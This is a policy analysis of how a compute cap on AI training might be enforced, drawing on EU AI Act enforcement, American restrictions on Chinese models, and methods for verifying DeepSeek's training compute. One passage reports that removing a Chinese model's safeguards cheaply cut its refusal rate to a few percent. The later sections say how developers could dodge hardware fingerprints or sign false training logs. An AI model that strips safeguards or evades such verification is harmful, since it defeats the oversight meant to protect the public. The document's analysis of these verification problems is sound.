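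The exemptions for open-source models require a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that they don't cover models with systemic risk, and that the duties on copyright and training content apply even to exempt models. H would therefore get no exemption.

The exemptions are poorly suited to enforcing a compute cap, though. A developer that publishes its weights and claims to have used 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to keep technical documentation, even though an authority would most want to check that claim. The Commission could still ask questions, but the developer might have no records to send.

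The Act also counts computation in a way that would leave D well below the threshold. Its recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble, includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training text, but doesn't mention the computation used to train the model that wrote the text. Suppose H has 400 billion weights and writes 100 billion pieces of text for D. At about two operations per weight for each piece, that adds 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 2 percent of D's own 5 × 10^24. The rule in *Keep the Future Human* would also count H's training.

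### A copyright rule for training abroad

The Act's copyright provisions are the closest it comes to a rule about training in other countries. EU law generally lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. Suppose a French newspaper reserves its rights, and H's developer copies the newspaper's archive in a country outside the EU that permits this. EU copyright law wouldn't normally apply, because the copying didn't take place in the EU.

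Under Article 53 of the Act, every provider must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and respect copyright holders' reservations of rights. *Recital 106* in the European Commission's online edition extends this to any provider on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The recital's stated reason, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower standards elsewhere. MARPOL's rule that ships of non-parties receive no more favourable treatment has the same purpose. The same argument could support a compute cap.

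It is uncertain how firmly recital 106 binds foreign developers. Quintais (2025) points out in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that copyright law is territorial and mainly regulates activities such as training under the law of the place where they happen. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes an "extraterritorial gap" between the two sets of rules. A recital helps judges interpret a law but can't create a duty alone, so a developer could argue that its policy to comply with EU copyright law need only cover copying which that law governs. A compute cap should put its rule on foreign training in a binding article to avoid this dispute.

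The AI Office also checks compliance lightly. According to *Recital 108* in the European Commission's edition, it should monitor whether a provider has met the copyright duties without verifying this or assessing the training data work by work. A developer could therefore publish a good copyright policy and not follow it. This may be a reasonable compromise for copyright, because newspapers and authors can look for signs of their own work and complain. But people outside the data centre would have no similar way to notice that H's training had gone on too long.

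### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, it has exclusive authority over general-purpose models. An investigation usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must set a deadline and warn the provider that it can impose fines for false or incomplete answers.

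If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can demand access through an API or other technical means and bring in independent experts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to depend only on what companies tell it. Such tests could reveal that H helps with cyberattacks, but not how much computation went into it.

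Article 93 of the Act gives the Commission its strongest power, which is to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The procedure is designed to correct a model's problems and keep it on sale.

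A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This is a weak deterrent for a profitable model. In the earlier example, H cost $1 billion and brought in $1.5 billion worldwide. If that revenue were the company's whole turnover, the maximum fine would be about $45 million, compared with a profit of $500 million. Losing the EU market would cost the company far more than the fine. The Commission may also struggle to collect money from a developer with no assets in Europe.

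### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training content and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

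TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Virkkunen, the first set of requests had about 10 recipients and the second had 20. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the second set alone. Nearly all the companies with the most advanced models are based outside Europe, so these requests were also the first steps directed at foreign providers. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she didn't name, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

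On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before. In further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on November 6, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. By early December there was no public sign that it had fined a provider or taken a general-purpose model off the market.

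The November questions also showed how much the Act depends on what companies know and report. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic were at least answering letters, whereas a developer in a haven would have more to hide and less reason to reply.

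The requests also indicate what the AI Office expects of foreign developers. Mätzler says the office expects them to have named a representative and to have either signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or complied in another way. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, so it benefits when they appoint someone. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories.

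It is unclear whether the large Chinese developers have signed this code or appointed representatives. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that none of them is among the roughly 190 signatories of another EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, but that is weak evidence of their position on this one. Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing document for an older Chinese model isn't necessarily a breach. European authorities that have acted against DeepSeek's app have mostly relied on data-protection law.

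European demand may make the Commission hesitate to exclude Chinese models. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-development software, and that one company cut its running costs by about 95 percent when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also faces criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

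### Copies that companies have already downloaded

H's developer could comply with a demand to withdraw the model by cutting off European API customers and deleting the weights from its own page. But Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission can't use it to make a bank in Milan delete a copy it has already downloaded.

The authorities would have more influence over companies that sell products containing H. National regulators supervise most such products and can order one off the market if it proves dangerous. H's developer might try to avoid the Act by forbidding use of the model in the EU. In that case, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that builds H into a product for the EU market as H's provider. A software firm in Lyon would then have to document a training run it knows nothing about. The firm would be safer choosing another model, so the rule works a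 little like the American presumption against goods from Xinjiang.

The Commission can also pressure the companies that distribute software. On December 2, 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. It made the request under a different law, the Digital Services Act. A similar request about H might get its app removed from the main app stores.

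### What the EU would have to add to refuse model H

The Act can ban a product outright, as it does these image generators, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover. But the ban applies to what a system does, wherever it comes from. H's developer could honestly document the 10^26 FLOP used to train it, test the model, reduce the risks and report incidents. The Commission would then have little basis for using Article 93, because exceeding 10^25 FLOP isn't an offence. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, but doing so would only change which developers have the extra duties.

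To refuse H, the European Parliament and the member governments would have to add a ban on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP after a certain date. They would probably also make the seller prove that its model complies. They could build on the existing duty to document computation, but they would have to remove the open-source exemption, at least for larger models. The AI Office would also need evidence from the training site, because its right to evaluate a model doesn't let it inspect a data centre in another country.

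The ban would also have to bind cloud companies, websites that host weights and businesses that run H themselves. To cover F and D, it would have to count H's training towards their totals. The Commission's guidelines currently treat F's developer as the provider of a new model only if it adds more than a third of H's training computation, and F adds 1 percent.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. Only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and just 22 percent of the provisions in the study were in binding law. A coalition of middle powers like the one eva_b describes would therefore have to create most of the disclosure duties that the EU already has before it could enforce a ban.

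Schwab and colleagues also report a disagreement about whether the Act changes models. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers more paperwork. The opposing view is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that making a separate version for each market costs too much, so signatories will follow the code worldwide. A compute cap would make the first strategy less useful, because paperwork doesn't change how much computation was used to train H. The developer could still sell a smaller model in Europe. Training one with 10^25 FLOP would add only a tenth to the computation it had used for H.

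## Restrictions on Chinese models, 2025 to 2026

Since January 2025, several governments have refused Chinese AI models because of where they come from. This is the closest real case to a refusal of model H, but officials object to the developer's nationality, to the risk that users' data will reach the Chinese authorities, or to possible security flaws. None of the measures depends on how much computation was used to train a model.

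The first restrictions targeted DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and offered a free chat app. The measures and proposals since then differ most in whether they cover downloaded weights and the models that other companies build on them.

| Measure | What it refuses | Downloaded weights? | Derivative models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App removals, 2025 | DeepSeek's own app | No | No |
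| Government device bans, from 2025 | DeepSeek on official devices | Mostly not addressed | Mostly not addressed |
| No Adversarial AI Act (proposed 2025) | Listed foreign AI in federal agencies | Unclear | Not addressed |
| US defence contracts, from June 2027 | Products that include a listed company's goods or services | Probably | Probably |
| Civilian DeepSeek order, July 2026 | DeepSeek in civilian agencies | Yes | Yes |
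| Senate import bill (proposed 2025) | Imports of Chinese AI technology | Yes | Unclear |
| Disclosure rule (under discussion) | Nothing, but companies must report use | Yes | Probably |

### Apps and government devices

In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with personal data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. The companies behind the app replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority then ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February at the privacy regulator's urging, changed its privacy policy and brought the app back in April. In June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it.

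None of the three regulators restricted the model's weights. Microsoft already offered R1 on its own cloud service when Italy issued its order, so a company in Milan could use the model without sending data to China. That is a good outcome for a privacy regulator, but if the objection were to how the developer trained R1, Microsoft's copy would be as unacceptable as the app.

Several governments quickly banned DeepSeek from official devices. The Pentagon's information technology agency began blocking it on January 28, 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia did the same within weeks. New York's ban covers the app on state-managed devices and networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments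 Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers.

An employer that controls the device can easily enforce such a ban, but it may not notice a Chinese model inside a service it buys or runs. In September 2026 Reuters found that a US government website was using a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to let visitors search proposed federal regulations. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the case and reports that the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

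### What American agencies may buy

Procurement rules can cover models like that one. They are also easier to defend legally than a general ban, because trade treaties largely exempt government purchases and because private citizens can still use the product.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would have created a public list of AI to keep out of federal agencies. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), offered by Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would have added the idea to the annual defence bill. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group that examines risks in government technology purchases, would have 60 days to list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", which means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The council would update the list at least every 180 days. Agencies would have to consider removing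 the listed AI, with exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical functions.

To get a model off the list, its owner would have to certify, with evidence, that no foreign adversary produced or developed it, and the council would have to reach the same conclusion. The seller would bear the burden of proof, as with goods from Xinjiang. A developer could succeed only by showing that the council was wrong about the model's origin, so better safeguards wouldn't help. A compute cap could use the same procedure with a different test, allowing a developer in the haven's country to get a small model off the list by proving that its training used less than 10^25 FLOP.

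Krishnamoorthi's definition of a foreign adversary entity also includes companies at least 20 percent owned by people or firms based in an adversary country. A Singapore laboratory with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder would count, but it might not if the shareholder cut its stake to 19 percent, even though the laboratory's model would be the same.

The amendment is vaguer about open weights. Agencies would have to consider removing AI "provided by" a listed entity, but an agency that rents a Chinese model from an American cloud company might argue that the American company provides it. The amendment also has no rule for Chinese models that American companies have fine-tuned.

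Congress restricted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' systems in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. It did so through that December's annual defence act. A restriction on one named company is easy to apply to that company's own app, but it does not cover Alibaba's models.

An older defence law covers more companies. The Pentagon keeps a list of what it considers Chinese military companies, and ExecutiveGov reports that the latest version includes Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies. According to Holland & Knight, from June 30, 2027 it also may not buy goods or services that include anything these companies produced or developed. That seems to cover software containing one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tuned or not. A contractor could still argue that a free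 file of weights is neither a good nor a service. eva_b's coalition plan leaves the same gap.

The broadest rule in force is the Department of Homeland Security's order on DeepSeek, which took effect on July 24, 2026, and became public in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (quoted from the order in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026).

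If the order applied to H instead of DeepSeek, it would cover F, since F's developer started from H's weights. It might also cover D, because "developed using" doesn't require any transfer of weights between the models. Read literally, the order could even cover an accounting program whose developers used DeepSeek to write the code. Trager and colleagues' rule on "any AI involved in product development" is equally broad. Both have the problem that the finished program may show no trace of the model.

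Contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must make a reasonable inquiry, including among subcontractors, into whether they supplied DeepSeek to the government or used it in contract work. If they find that they did, they must report it within three business days. Because the inquiry only has to be reasonable, they do not have to test every program they own, but a supplier's false answer may go unnoticed.

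The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own DeepSeek orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) points out that only the civilian order extends to products developed with DeepSeek. By themselves, these orders therefore bar a product built on DeepSeek's weights from the Treasury but perhaps not from the Pentagon.

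Most of the reasons for the civilian order concern DeepSeek's own service. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin noted that the company stores data in China, where the authorities can demand it, and that its service collects users' personal information. Neither concern applies to a copy of the weights on an agency's own servers. Mullin's warning that the models may contain malware or other security flaws does apply to such a copy, but his published evidence was about flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

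Agencies could ask for exceptions, such as for critical work, within 60 days of the order. The secretary must review the order every year. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists what a request must contain, including any other steps the agency would take to reduce the risk. A compute cap would probably need exceptions too, at least for researchers who study forbidden models.

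### What Airbnb and DoorDash disclosed

These purchasing rules do not cover most private use. In April 2026 two House committees began investigating that use by sending letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They later added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that, in the first letters, the committees asked the companies why they had chosen Chinese models and what contact they had had with the developers.

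The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published their joint report on November 20. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model answers about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. DoorDash could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

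Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so a regulator who searched their accounts for such payments would find none. The $5,000 threshold implies that DoorDash's 25 families cost at least $125,000 in total to run, which could easily go unnoticed in a large company's cloud bill. If H were free to download, its use in party countries would be just as hard to detect.

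The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Yeni Şafak reports that they didn't establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive information because they used Chinese models. The committees' argument is more about future dependence. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen consider models harder to remove, because a company can rename an adapted model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

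Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year, according to the summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since an engineer may download a model repeatedly without deploying it, or download it once to serve many customers. But in October Chinese models also took the top three places by the amount of text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

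### Proposals for private companies

The committees made 12 recommendations, which would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They would also forbid using federal cybersecurity grants to buy Chinese models. An ordinary company like Airbnb could still use Qwen.

The committees propose finding the models through a standard for recording their origin and an "AI bill of materials". Software companies already use bills of materials, which list the outside code in a program so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI version would list the models in a product, so the entry for F would have to name H. However, the list would rely on the seller to fill it in truthfully. The public learned which Chinese model Anysphere had used for Cursor's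 flagship model only after an outside developer identified it. A false entry would at least be a clear offence that the authorities could prosecute, whereas today a company may stay silent.

Nothing in the report has become law. Both chairmen are Republicans and will lose their posts when control of the House changes in January 2027. The effort could still continue, since Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, wrote one of the broadest proposals.

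Treasury and White House officials have discussed a milder measure, which would make companies like Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to The Straits Times, the aim is to discourage their use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, and it isn't clear whether the idea has much support within the Trump administration. Disclosure might deter a bank that fears for its reputation, but it might have less effect on DoorDash, since many of its customers probably don't care which model handles their orders.

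In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested a harsher measure, sanctions on Chinese developers found to have stolen intellectual property by training on the outputs of American models. Financial sanctions block a company's property and payments, so they would hurt a developer that sells subscriptions to Americans. They would have much less effect on Airbnb's use of Qwen, because Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for it.

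The most far-reaching proposal is a Senate bill that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in January 2025. It would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, apparently including downloads by private individuals, and violators would face criminal penalties under export-control law. Congress hasn't passed it. To enforce such a ban, the government would have to find out what people keep on their own computers.

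The Commerce Department could instead act only against sellers. It can block technology deals that involve foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky had to stop selling its products in the United States and then stop updating them, but customers who kept using their copies faced no penalty. They had good reason to switch, because antivirus software without updates soon misses new viruses. A downloaded model keeps working after its developer leaves the market, although it gradually falls behind newer models.

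Commerce used the same power in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars. That rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own commercial purposes and hasn't shared the result. If Commerce treated weights the same way, a carmaker could use the original H but not a private fine-tuned version like F. The exemption makes some sense for code that anyone can inspect for hidden functions. A similar exemption would be a mistake in a compute cap, because publishing H's weights doesn't reduce the computation used to train it.

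### Free speech and the cost of switching

An American ban on downloading or sharing weights would face free-speech objections under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether weights get the same protection. People can't read billions of numbers the way they read a program, but researchers do share and study them. Foreign origin wouldn't remove any protection the weights have. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

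To defend a ban on Chinese models, the government would probably cite *TikTok v. Garland*. In that 2025 case the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose American distribution. The justices relied on the government's interest in preventing China from collecting data on about 170 million American users. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but it would give much weaker support for a ban on Airbnb's copy of Qwen, which runs on American servers.

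The emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions doesn't let the president regulate imports of "informational materials", and federal judges blocked Donald Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 partly for that reason. Model weights might also count as informational materials, so a lasting ban would be legally safer if Congress authorized it by statute.

The disclosure rule might also be challenged in court. The Securities and Exchange Commission once required some companies to state on their websites that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that this requirement violated the First Amendment, and reaffirmed its decision a year later. A statement that an Alibaba model answers customers' messages is plainer and less accusatory, so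 a rule requiring it would have a better chance of being upheld.

A compute cap would be easier to defend than a ban on Chinese models, because it applies to models from every country, regardless of their output or developer. Judges and trade panels would still ask what banning a model achieves if anyone can download it abroad.

Companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The chairmen acknowledged this in their letter to DoorDash, published in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The committees also looked at a recent independent ranking of open-weight models in which, according to Bot Mutiny, the best American model came tenth and six of those above it were Chinese. The economic objection to a ban is that it would push start-ups towards weaker open models or more expensive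 subscriptions from a few large American companies. Those companies would gain from a ban, so their support for it deserves some suspicion.

DoorDash's answers suggest that a ban would disrupt some companies much more than others. If most uses can move to another model almost immediately, a ban with several months' notice might be only a nuisance for a large company. A start-up whose only product is a fine-tuned Chinese model would have to rebuild it. The parties could reduce this disruption by refusing H before companies had built anything on it. American officials, by contrast, are debating restrictions on models that thousands of businesses may already use.

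Some of the committees' own evidence supports stricter rules. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous to release. Removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost an estimated $4,400. Bot Mutiny reports that doing so cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. A government that admitted such a model because of its safeguards would have little assurance that users would keep them.

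### Hosted models can be switched off

The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly a government can cut off a hosted model. Anthropic could suspend access because it controlled the servers holding the weights and customers could only send requests. The government had to deal with only one company and could reverse the decision within weeks.

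The directive concerned an American company that obeys American orders. A party to a compute cap couldn't count on the same cooperation from H's developer, but it could still act through local banks, app stores and network operators. Most customers who relied on H would then lose access at the same time.

With open weights, the equivalent order would have to go to everyone with a copy. Suppose 5,000 companies in party countries had downloaded H and 95 percent obeyed an order to delete it. The remaining 250 could still run H, and any of them could pass it on. The authorities could quickly shut down the copies held by large cloud companies, which would probably end most commercial use, but the weights would still be available.

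American policy towards Zhipu has the same weakness. The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it but doesn't stop them from using what it publishes. Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.AI, offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

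In October 2026 China's government itself proposed export controls on the weights of very large or highly ranked Chinese models. One test would cover models trained on what it calls "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters, which include the weights. An official could count the parameters from the model file but couldn't tell from it how much computation was used in training. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while the government considers comments on the draft.

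If a haven's government adopted such controls, it could stop H from leaving the country far more effectively than the parties could stop H from entering theirs, because the government could act before anyone published the weights. The Chinese draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain.

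## DeepSeek and the problem of proving how a model was trained

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million, and people have argued about the figure since. Critics suspected that the company had used more chips than it reported, or better ones that the United States doesn't let Chinese companies buy. The parties to a compute cap would have similar doubts about model H, so the dispute is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn about a training run.

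### The declared cost and the alleged chips

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). Pretraining used 2.664 million, extending the model to handle longer texts used 119,000, and later training used 5,000.

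DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. As the report acknowledges, this figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also seems to leave out the cost of training the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of export controls. He published no evidence. Even if he was right, a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one training run. A compute cap applies to the run, so the number of chips a company owns shows only how much compute it could have used.

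### Whether V3's figures fit together

Outsiders can estimate V3's computation in two ways and compare the results. The first uses the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text: about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. V3 has 671 billion weights but sends each token through only some of its parts, so only 37 billion weights are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

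6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The second estimate uses the chips. An H800 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the same as an H100:

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The chips therefore worked at about a third of their rated speed, which is plausible for a large run. If the training had required more computation than the chips could perform at their full rated speed, at least one of DeepSeek's figures would probably have been false. For example, if DeepSeek had claimed to use all 671 billion weights for every token, the training would have required 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the chips' maximum.

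The ceiling depends on how precisely the chips calculate. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the true ceiling could be close to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip-hours alone therefore wouldn't prove that V3's training stayed within a cap of 10^25 FLOP. A treaty would also have to state how to count an 8-bit operation. The American chip rules multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits, so they give an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one.

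This check catches a false report only if its figures are inconsistent, because an inspector has to rely on the developer for the number of tokens and chip-hours. Suppose H has 400 billion weights, all of them active. Its developer could report 4 trillion tokens instead of 42 trillion, and 6.7 million H100-hours instead of 70 million. Those figures would be consistent with each other, and H would appear to be within the cap.

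The finished weights also don't show which training runs the developer abandoned or which country the chips were in. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll V3 back to an earlier state during training, but nobody could confirm that from the weights.

### V4-Pro comes within 3 percent of the cap

DeepSeek has since published model sizes and token counts for two newer models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the company's pretraining figures.

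| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of a 10^25 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

The formula is too rough to show whether V4-Pro exceeds the cap. It omits the computation used to relate distant parts of a text to each other, which can be considerable for a model trained on texts of up to a million tokens. It also omits all training after pretraining, when DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. If the omitted computation came to more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP, V4-Pro would be over the cap.

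V4's training was also less stable than V3's. When the model's errors suddenly jumped, DeepSeek's software returned to a slightly earlier point in training and continued with a different method. The discarded steps used computation but contributed nothing to the finished model. An authority would have to decide in advance whether to count them, because a developer this close to the cap would otherwise choose the most favourable method.

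The chip half of the check is harder to repeat for V4. DeepSeek gave V3's chip-hours in the introduction to that model's report, but the V4 report gives none in its introduction or its description of the training set-up. DeepSeek mentions testing one part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that doesn't show which chips it used to train the model.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in the weights

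On November 12, 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published new evidence about the chips DeepSeek used for V4. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* covers six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. All six contain patterns that match Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100. The United States doesn't allow companies to export Blackwell chips to China. American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using them, but had published no technical evidence.

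Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. They come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. The chip divides this job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on the chip's design. In DePue's simplified example, which Kasanmascheff gives in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Two types of chip can therefore put the same numbers in different places.

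Training overwrites most of these numbers, but weights for symbols that never appear in the training text can keep their original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that matched these preserved values. He then ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced the preserved values in V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the method also correctly identified the hardware used for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

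This is strong evidence that someone created V4-Flash's starting values on a Blackwell chip. The evidence is weaker for the other five models, because an AMD chip with about half its processing units switched off can produce the same layout, though that would be an odd way to train a model. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

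The fingerprint doesn't settle the earlier dispute about V3, because H100s and H800s leave the same fingerprint. It also can't show where V4 was trained or for how long. A developer could create the starting values on one chip and train the model on others. Now that DePue has published his method, a developer could avoid leaving a fingerprint by creating the values on an ordinary processor.

DePue's group estimated from V4-Pro's size and the amount of its training text that training the model took thousands of Blackwell chips two to three months. About 2,000 B200s running at a third of their rated speed could perform 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in two and a half months, so the estimate is plausible, if perhaps a little high. But the estimate relies on the number of tokens DeepSeek reported, so it can't verify that number.

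### Signed logs and repeated training

Better evidence has to come from records that the developer makes during the training run. In the simplest version, the developer's software regularly saves a checkpoint (a copy of the current weights) and logs the data, settings and chips used since the last one. It then calculates a short code, called a hash, from the log and checkpoint. Changing either one changes the hash. The developer signs the hash and immediately sends it to an inspector, who learns nothing about the model from it but can later use it to check whether the developer has rewritten the log.

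Signing takes almost no computation. Storage is more demanding, since one V4-Pro checkpoint takes up about 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. But a developer can sign a false log as easily as a true one.

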